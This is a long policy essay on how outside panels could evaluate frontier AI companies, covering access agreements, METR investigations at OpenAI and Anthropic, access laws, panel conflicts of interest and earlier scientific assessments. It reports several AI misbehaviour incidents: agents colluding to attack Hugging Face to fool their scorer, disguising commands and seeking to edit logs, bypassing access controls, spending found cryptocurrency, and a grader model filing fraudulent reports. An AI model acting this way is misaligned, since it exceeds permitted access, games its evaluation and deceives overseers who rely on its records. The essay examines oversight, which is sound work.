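Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, because a company can't recall stolen weights and a competitor could use a model's raw reasoning to train its own model.

Testing can also cause harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. During the test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. A scientific society with less experience of such tests would have to show that it could contain the model.

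In six days, one outside investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, which the company provided free. It also took up the time of researchers who were still investigating the same incident. Companies could not provide this much access and staff time to every group that asked.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' association, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts". That leaves each company to decide which contexts are appropriate, so a company could refuse access when the results might embarrass it.

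Most security concerns affect how a panel works more than whether it can work. Members could use company computers on company premises and take out only notes that someone had checked. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed frontier AI audits, discuss "clean rooms", where auditors can inspect sensitive material without removing it. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

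A dozen professors serving on a panel alongside their regular jobs could not all spend months in a company's offices. A few could do so and brief the others, much as only some members of the National Research Council's encryption committee received secret briefings. Those few would have to tell their colleagues and the report's readers whether the confidential evidence supported the published argument.

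### What outsiders get in 2026

Government institutes have some of the best access. The UK institute tests models, including versions with safeguards removed, by agreement with the companies. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Both can handle classified information, which helps them test for weapons-related abilities, but their governments decide what they publish.

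METR has more experience working inside AI companies than any other independent group. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", partly to protect its working relationships.

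In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and office space, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A scientific society could contribute both by recruiting specialists METR lacks and publishing test methods for others to use.

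Even this falls short of what Brundage and colleagues proposed. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit that relies heavily on information the company provides to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A society study would be near the bottom of this scale. That may be enough for a company that wants to be believed, but the panel should not claim to have ruled out deception.

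Researchers without an agreement with the company have to use the public version of a model, and have little legal protection. At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". But an outsider who tries to make a model produce dangerous material may break its terms of use and lose the account. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests of a model's answers about, say, viruses.

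### Two investigations at AI companies

Two recent evaluations show what good access looks like in practice. METR worked on both.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the first investigation, which concerned the Hugging Face hack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their work.

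The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The staffing figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Six days on site, over three visits | Just over eleven weeks |
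| Staff | Three people | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About fifteen interviews |
| Payment | None, apart from free model use | None, apart from free model use |
| Who could edit | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
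| Withheld from the public | Some figures, and all but 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased model that the company had since shut down and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded other questions, such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well the safeguards worked. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But a narrow scope can keep as much from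 the public as a redaction can, and readers can overlook it more easily.

The return visits mattered a great deal. OpenAI had planned for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it shared another 1,196, some of them duplicates, that covered nearly all the agents that had used the message board. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, so a panel that had to leave after two days would have published that mistake.

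The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a typical transcript has 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. Reading all 1,300 would take one person about 65 working years. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A panel could repeat part of the analysis with a model from another developer. To protect OpenAI's secrets, the panel might have to use a model with public weights that could run on OpenAI's own machines.

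The records were not fully reliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious, but the agents had also looked for ways to edit their logs. A panel should ask for records from systems that the models could not alter.

METR spent the equivalent of about 140 working days for one person at Anthropic, compared with at most 18 at OpenAI. It estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark calculation behind that estimate gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR did the analysis. METR probably chose a figure near two partly because of evidence that readers cannot see.

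Anthropic said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a good explanation of why research is speeding up might help a competitor speed up its own. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they still have to take on trust.

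METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who can compel access

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest access law. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself through the developer's interface or by other means, including access to source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

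The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and the Act set up a scientific panel to advise the Commission. Members of a scientific society could serve as individuals, but they would work for the Commission under its confidentiality rules. The society could not choose the question or publish the result as its own.

A society might get more access through the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. With some exceptions, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models on the market, including the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication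 by more than 30 working days.

This promise is the closest thing a society has to a right of access. A society could apply to be one of the evaluators, but each company sets its own selection criteria and could choose someone else. The promise covers only models on the market, so it would not help with the unreleased systems that worry the companies' own staff.

US state laws require companies to disclose information, but not to give outsiders access to their models or records. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and those reports are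 exempt from public records requests. The law protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it might not protect an employee who gave documents about those dangers to a scientific society.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. It gives societies no right of access either.

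The federal arrangement is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which the US government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare argued that the government was in practice running a licensing system, because it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that month. Either way, the access goes to the government. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release details of how the framework worked.

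In September, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says they pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge of that kind lets a company choose its evaluator. None of these rules gives a scientific society a legal right to inspect a frontier model or a company's records, so it would have to negotiate access.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved. In September it released six under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 in total.

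A panel would find it very hard to get the details of an incident from outside the company. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The website's owner might have noticed the download, but only OpenAI could see that the model had repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical and then carried on. OpenAI's records also showed that the automated grader had marked some of the responses correct, which matters because training can reinforce behaviour that a grader rewards.

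In another case, a model found cryptocurrency wallet details that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was effectively abandoned, and spent some of it to finish its task. In a third, a model working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings. Companies often use AI models to check other models, so this last case is relevant to how far a panel should trust a company's test results.

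But 19 cases do not show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. The rate would be about one in 500 if they came from 10,000 comparable runs, and about one in 500,000 if they came from 10 million. A panel would need to know the number of runs, how the company searched them and what it counted as a case.

The dates are also hard to interpret. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often did not discover or disclose them until months later. Its models may have behaved worse in those months, or it may have searched those months more thoroughly. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Blocking access should reduce the number of incidents, while wider monitoring should increase the number OpenAI finds. A panel could not separate these two effects using only a list of published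 cases.

A company's search of its own records can miss incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's AI search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of four cases in which Claude had accessed another organisation's systems without permission. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. A panel could not check that result by reading a random sample, because it would have to read more than half of the transcripts, or about 250 million, to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of the four cases.

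The panel could instead run its own search and compare the results, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose a company has listed 19 cases and the panel finds 12, of which 4 are on the list. The list then seems to contain about a third of all cases, so the total would be around 57. This works only if the two searches are independent. If both use the same AI monitor, they will tend to miss the same cases and the estimate will be too low.

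Companies also choose how to describe what they publish. OpenAI did not name the government website, perhaps for a good security reason, but the omission made its account harder to check. A panel should not treat a long list of incidents as a sign that a company is unusually dangerous. A company that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither, and if panels punish it for that, others will stop looking. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wanted all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Common rules for what to log would make the companies' figures easier to compare.

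### Terms to agree before the work starts

A panel has the most bargaining power before it begins, while the company still wants the credibility a study could bring. It should first secure the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

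Some redactions are reasonable, as long as the agreement limits them to categories such as security details and specified trade secrets. The company should explain each one in writing by a deadline, after which the panel can publish. The EU code's limit of 30 working days would be a sensible starting point, given that the 1987 security review took seven months. If the two sides disagree, someone both trust could read the disputed passage and decide.

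The panel also needs the right to say what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, as METR did at Anthropic. In reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the company's redactions and said whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. A panel could do the same for redactions to its own report.

A scientific society would need a term that METR's agreements lack, giving at least some members of its review committee access to the unredacted report and the confidential evidence behind it. Otherwise the society would be vouching for conclusions that its own reviewers could not check.

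The agreement should let the panel follow the evidence beyond the original questions. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate the Claude hacking incidents, and the two can agree to extend that. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. A panel should ask for the same terms, and for a promise that the company will not penalize employees for speaking to the panel.

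A company should not be able to withdraw without the public noticing, so the society could announce at the start which companies had agreed to take part and what it would ask of them. Each company should get a draft of the report and a few weeks to point out factual errors, and the society should publish any objections that the panel rejects.

Finally, the company should preserve the exact models, transcripts and test settings for a year or two after publication, under whatever security it chooses. Outsiders could redo the calculation in the 2022 missile defence report, which is how they found that it used the wrong interceptor speed. Nobody could repeat an AI study's tests if the company had deleted the model.

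## Who could pay for and sit on an independent AI panel?

Good terms of access won't help a panel much if readers distrust its members. Most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them, and many hold shares in those companies. Academics often rely on the same companies for grants, computing power or jobs for their students. Other specialists belong to groups that campaign about AI risk or against regulation, and have already taken public positions. If a society excluded all of these people, the remaining panel might not know enough to question a company's engineers.

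### How much researchers depend on the companies

In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 145 in academia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry's share was about 63 per cent. But the number entering academia had nearly doubled in two years, while the number entering industry had hardly changed.

Independent experts on AI in general are fairly easy to find, since universities produced 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies only 11.5 per cent. Independent experts on frontier models are much rarer, because companies release a growing share of the notable models and publish less of the influential research. Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most cited of 2022, but only 6 among those of 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at five AI conferences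 since a peak in 2018–2021.

Estimates of how many researchers take the companies' money depend on the measure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10 per cent acknowledged industry funding, and 51 per cent public or non-profit funding. The industry figure is a lower bound, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders, and the data leave out NeurIPS.

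For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the public records of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants, student funding or jobs from any of 14 technology companies at any point in their careers. Of the 148 whose history they could establish, 84 per cent had at least one such tie. They could not classify the other 119, so the figure for all 267 is between 47 and 91 per cent. These were elite departments, and the count included internships from decades ago, which would be a weak reason to exclude anyone from a panel. Still, of the 33 professors with a known history who had published on AI ethics, 32 had a tie.

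### What the sponsors pay for

Scientific societies take company money too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main society, listed Amazon, Alibaba, Huawei, Google, Baidu and a Singapore government agency among the sponsors of its January 2026 conference, but not OpenAI or Anthropic (AAAI, 2025). The most expensive sponsorship package cost $50,000, so the society could probably risk offending any one sponsor.

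NeurIPS takes much more. In 2019 it received $3.7 million from sponsors and $5.3 million in registration fees. NeurIPS (2020) said the fees alone paid for the scientific programme, which cost $3.4 million. They would also have covered the $1.5 million spent on travel grants, childcare and similar support. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc* show contributions of $2.7 million in the year to May 2024, presumably mostly from sponsors. Without that money, the foundation would still have taken in $8.1 million, slightly more than it spent. It also had $17 million in net assets, much of it a reserve in case a conference is cancelled.

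NeurIPS could therefore survive without sponsors, and could even pay for a modest study itself. Its attendees may find it harder to be independent, because NeurIPS advertises the conference to exhibitors as an "extraordinary recruiting opportunity", and a young researcher hoping for a job has a reason not to offend the exhibitors.

### Which ties can a society manage?

A society can deal with a prospective panelist's ties in three basic ways: disclose them, exclude the person, or balance that person with someone who leans the other way.

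| Tie | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Shares in Anthropic, or a current grant from Google | Exclusion |
| Career dependence | A laboratory that needs free computing power, or students who need jobs | Exclusion in clear cases, and members from other fields |
| Prior public commitment | A signature on a call for a pause, or a campaign against regulation | Disclosure and balance |
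| Shared professional outlook | A habit of looking for danger in the model and not in how people use it | Balance between fields |

Balancing a panel with members from rival companies does little to offset financial conflicts of interest. A shareholder in OpenAI and a shareholder in Anthropic are rivals, but both would lose money if a panel persuaded governments to halt frontier training. Publicly stated positions are easier to balance because readers can see them, though a panel of committed opponents may reach no verdict, as happened with the ACM's encryption panel.

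Researchers often don't disclose their ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found that 49 per cent had ties, but only 20 per cent disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the journal's own rules covered. These counts of ties are probably too low, because when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

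In the same study, only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a tie, so a rule excluding everyone with one would leave plenty of people. But authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, so the rule would remove nearly all of the most prominent researchers. AI research may differ from social media research, but companies control the data in both fields.

A shared outlook is the hardest tie to deal with, because the people who have it may not notice it. Funders can encourage it without changing any results. Abdalla and Abdalla recall that the tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. They do not claim that technology companies are deliberately doing the same. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research concentrates on testing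 and alignment before release and pays less attention to problems in use, such as bias. A panel of researchers trained in that tradition might test a model thoroughly but hardly examine how a hospital or power company uses it.

None of these ties determines what a person will conclude. Several people who worked at weapons laboratories helped write the 1987 beam weapons study, which disappointed the Pentagon.

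### The psychologists' task force on interrogation

The American Psychological Association handled such ties badly. In 2005, after press reports about the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, it set up a task force on whether psychologists could ethically assist with military interrogations. Six of the nine voting members worked for or advised the military or intelligence agencies.

The task force met for three days in June and decided that psychologists could take part in interrogations to help keep them safe, legal, ethical and effective. Claremont Graduate University's *Light on the Darkness* tells the story of Jean Maria Arrigo, a member who reluctantly agreed and later spoke out. The task force defined torture by US law, which was more permissive than the Geneva Conventions. One of the association's directors, who attended as an observer, was married to the psychologist who led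 the team supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. The board then approved the report in an "emergency" session, bypassing the association's governing council. In 2006, however, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association barred their members from taking part in military interrogations, according to Common Dreams (2015).

The association denied wrongdoing for years. In 2014 its board hired David Hoffman, a Sidley Austin lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, concluded that association officials had colluded with the Defense Department over the task force and its report, and described a "secret joint venture" between the two in later years. They found that the association's main motive was to "curry favor"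 with the department, a major employer of psychologists. According to the review, the association's ethics director had also worked for the department as a contractor, helping to train psychologists for interrogation work.

Susan McDaniel, a member of the committee that received the review, accepted that collusion had influenced the task force's creation, membership and report, according to Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2015). The association's ethics director left, and in August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations.

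A rule about shareholdings would not have caught these ties, which were mostly jobs, a marriage and a profession's hopes of growth. The people who chose the members knew about many of them. The review reports that a staff member tried and failed to raise the problem of the marriage. Disclosure works only if the board is willing to act on it, and this board's association wanted something from the department. A computing society whose members want jobs at AI companies has a similar motive. It could ask an outside body, such as a national academy or a society in another field, to approve the panel's members.

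The review drew strong criticism. Five psychologists, including two former employees of the association, sued Hoffman, the law firm and the association for defamation, alleging false statements and reckless disregard for the truth, according to The Psychology Times' *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (2018). Critics also said Hoffman had overlooked military rules, already in force in 2005, that forbade abuse. If so, a task force that deferred to those rules was less permissive than he suggested. According to the *Hoffman Report* page of the Society for Military Psychology, the association's own military division, the society set up a task force to respond, and the law firm issued a revised version of the review in September 2015.

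A trial court dismissed the suit. An appeal panel then struck down part of the law that had limited the psychologists' access to evidence, but in January 2024 the full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case, according to the News/Media Alliance. The appeal concerned the rules for such lawsuits more than whether the review was accurate. Hoffman could not compel outsiders to talk, and "collusion" is his interpretation of what officials wrote and did. The task force's membership and the hurried vote are much harder to dispute, and they would have damaged its credibility even if everyone had acted in good faith.

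### Who could pay

Two foundations gave $400,000 for the 1987 beam weapons study, or about $1.2 million today. An AI panel could cost far more, because the six-day investigation at OpenAI alone used about $400,000 worth of model access. A company that provides such access for free is effectively a sponsor. The panel could reduce this conflict of interest by asking every company for the same free access, publishing its value, and paying for everything else from other sources.

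Foundations are the obvious source of money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a group to watch for signs that humans are losing control of AI, suggests a budget of $50 million over two to three years, mainly from philanthropy. It also warns that AI safety philanthropy comes mostly from the United States and Britain, and that any concentrated interest could capture the group. Donors can also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A panel that took his money would face suspicion from people who think the risks are exaggerated and from Anthropic's competitors.

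A government-funded panel could also face conflicts of interest. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes officials who own shares in companies they regulate and former policymakers who join AI companies.

Mixed funding has worked well in at least one field. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, gets about half of its core money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle manufacturers. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and demanded the confidential data behind them. The institute obtained the data and gave them to an independent team, which confirmed the main findings in 2000, even though the carmakers funding the institute had little reason to want that result.

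The physicists' 1975 reactor study was also funded by one agency with a stake and one without. In both cases, though, a public agency was willing to share the cost. An AI panel could copy this arrangement if several companies and foundations paid into one fund before the panel chose any members or questions, and could not withdraw the money later.

### Witnesses, votes and dissents

A panel can ban financial ties and still have informed members. The National Research Council's encryption committee had such a ban and could include a retired NSA official. Abdalla and Abdalla favour going further and largely ending financial relationships between companies and academics because, they argue, disclosure only shows that a problem exists. For a single panel, it would be more practical to exclude current employees, shareholders and anyone with recent company funding, but hear from them as witnesses.

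The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets experts with a conflict of interest attend its meetings as "invited specialists", who share their knowledge but take no part in the final judgement. Christopher Portier, who worked part-time for an environmental campaign group, was an invited specialist at the 2015 meeting that classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Industry critics used his ties, including later paid work for lawyers suing the manufacturer, to attack the result, even though he had no vote. Removing an expert's vote limits their influence but doesn't stop opponents from complaining about it. An AI panel could also publish its witnesses' statements so that readers could compare them with its conclusions.

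A panel can also let members disagree in print. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman signed the report of the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but insisted on adding his own appendix. Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A consensus text might have played down that difference. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. A company could quote whichever dissent suits it, so dissenters should have to identify the evidence or assumption behind their disagreement.

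### The science court and tests agreed in advance

In the 1960s Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed a court for disputed scientific facts. A presidential task force he led published a version in 1976. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* describes how it would have worked. The judges would be impartial scientists from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the evidence without a stake in the dispute. Experts on each side would testify and cross-examine one another. The judges would then publish their findings, which would have no legal force.

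The science court idea has had very little testing. Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* reports that the US Department of Energy used a similar procedure in spring 1977 to compare alternative approaches to nuclear fusion. The department was choosing between research programmes in its own area, a much easier task than settling a public dispute. The same year, Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, tried to set up a science court for a dispute over a power line's route. Farmers who opposed the line wanted to argue about its health effects and whether the state needed it at all, and the court never met.

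An AI court could break down in the same way if one side wanted to discuss a model's failure rate and the other wanted to discuss whether anyone should build it. The wording of the factual question also matters. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, pointed out that judges could almost never reject a claim that something has harmful effects, because they would need evidence ruling out every conceivable form of illness. Judges would have the same trouble answering no to "Is this model dangerous?" They could more easily judge a claim that the model escapes a specified test network in at least one of every 100 attempts.

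Opponents can also design a test together and say beforehand what each side expects. Supporters of two leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness did this, and other researchers collected data from 256 volunteers. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side abandoned its theory, but they could no longer say that the test was unfair or that they had predicted something else.

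In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks discussing why they disagreed. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Long, good-faith discussion barely narrowed the gap, partly because few events in the next several years would have helped show which side was right.

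An AI panel could find this out before paying for a test. If it planned to repeat the biology trial with newer models, for example, it could ask experts on both sides how much each possible result would change their estimates of the risk. If hardly any of them would change their estimates, the trial might still help in setting safeguards, but the panel should not present it as a way to settle the argument about catastrophe.

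## What have scientific bodies already assessed about AI?

Scientific bodies have published four recent assessments of AI that are broad enough to compare with the physicists' studies. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) reviewed the state of AI research. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), written for the US National Academies, examined whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarised the evidence on general-purpose AI for a group of governments. A scientific panel appointed by the UN General Assembly published its first findings in July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

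| Assessment | Independence | Access | Reception | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel (society study) | The society's president chose the members | Members' expertise, published research and a survey | The press quoted the survey against company forecasts | None documented |
| Cybersecurity consultation (academy report) | The academies chose the subject and a family fund paid | Published research and advice from outside experts | Attention had moved to newer models by the time it appeared | None documented |
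| International AI Safety Report (government-commissioned) | Governments nominated advisers, but the experts controlled the text | Published research | Governments, including Australia's, circulated it | None documented |
| UN panel (government-commissioned) | The General Assembly appointed the members | Mostly existing evidence | The United States voted against the panel | Supplies evidence to UN talks on AI |

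Of the four reports, only AAAI's is by a scientific society. All four mainly summarise what other people have published, although AAAI added a survey of its own.

### AAAI's panel

AAAI held a presidential panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. For a new panel, Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and then the society's president, chose 24 experienced colleagues. They began in the summer of 2024, worked mostly through monthly online calls, met in person for one day in January 2025 and published their report in March. It covers 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics.

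The panel was fairly independent of the companies that build frontier models. Of its 25 members, including Rossi, 21 listed a university as an employer, and none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But three people from outside the panel helped with the chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and two of them worked at Google and Microsoft.

The report went through less checking than an APS study would. Rossi picked the members herself, and her introduction mentions no outside review and describes the findings as the members' own opinions. One chapter credits Google with SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that OpenAI researchers created. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusions, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

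### Would scaling up lead to general intelligence?

The best-known result came from AAAI's survey of its community, in which 76 per cent of those who answered the question thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students. But respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. According to AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent chose the gap between AI's image and reality, and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76 per cent represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Those who answered the AGI questions may also have held stronger views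 than those who skipped them.

*Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, Barfield's story for the news agency AFP, contrasted the researchers' answers to AAAI with company leaders' predictions that computers would soon outstrip humans. The story described the question as one about scaling up large language models, but AAAI had asked about all current approaches, so the researchers' doubts were broader than readers might have thought. AAAI had not asked them to assess any particular company's evidence.

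AI has improved a great deal since the panel was writing, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year. Models have also contributed to proofs of famous open problems since the panel's work.

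This progress does not show that the majority was wrong, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and programming without matching people at most other work. The question was also ambiguous. Companies have built larger models, but they have also changed how they train them, for example by rewarding long chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Respondents could disagree about whether that counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new one. Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, they could therefore still disagree about whether the 76 per cent had been wrong.

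Another answer from the same survey looks weaker today. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Language models now do research-level mathematics with a much smaller symbolic part, often just a program that checks the finished proof. But proofs may be an unusual case, because a computer can check them.

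Some of the obstacles the panel listed are also more outdated than others. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning and memory among the abilities the panel thought were missing. Models that complete software tasks lasting several hours must be able to plan to some extent. Their success is much weaker evidence about whether they can keep learning from experience after training ends. The survey is therefore still reasonable evidence that many researchers doubted one route to AGI in early 2025, but it is poor evidence of what models can do now or what the same researchers now think. AAAI could update the researchers' views fairly easily by surveying them again.

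### The National Academies' longer reports

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, September 2026) lists the academies' main work on the subject, including two full committee reports, one on AI and the future of work and one on AI in the life sciences.

Both studies were slow because they began with an official order. Congress required the study of work in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, and the academies released the report almost four years later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about halfway through that period. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Defense Department to commission the biology study, which appeared in March 2025.

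The biology committee judged that existing AI tools could not design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to write working genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are much simpler than the ones that cause epidemics, and the researchers had used a known virus as a template, so the committee's judgement was only partly out of date.

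### The cybersecurity consultation

The National Academies' 2026 consultation was an attempt to work faster. The academies convened it themselves, without a request from a government agency, citing growing interest in the subject. The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for it. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) describes a separate meeting in April, requested by the National Science Foundation, on how to secure AI systems.

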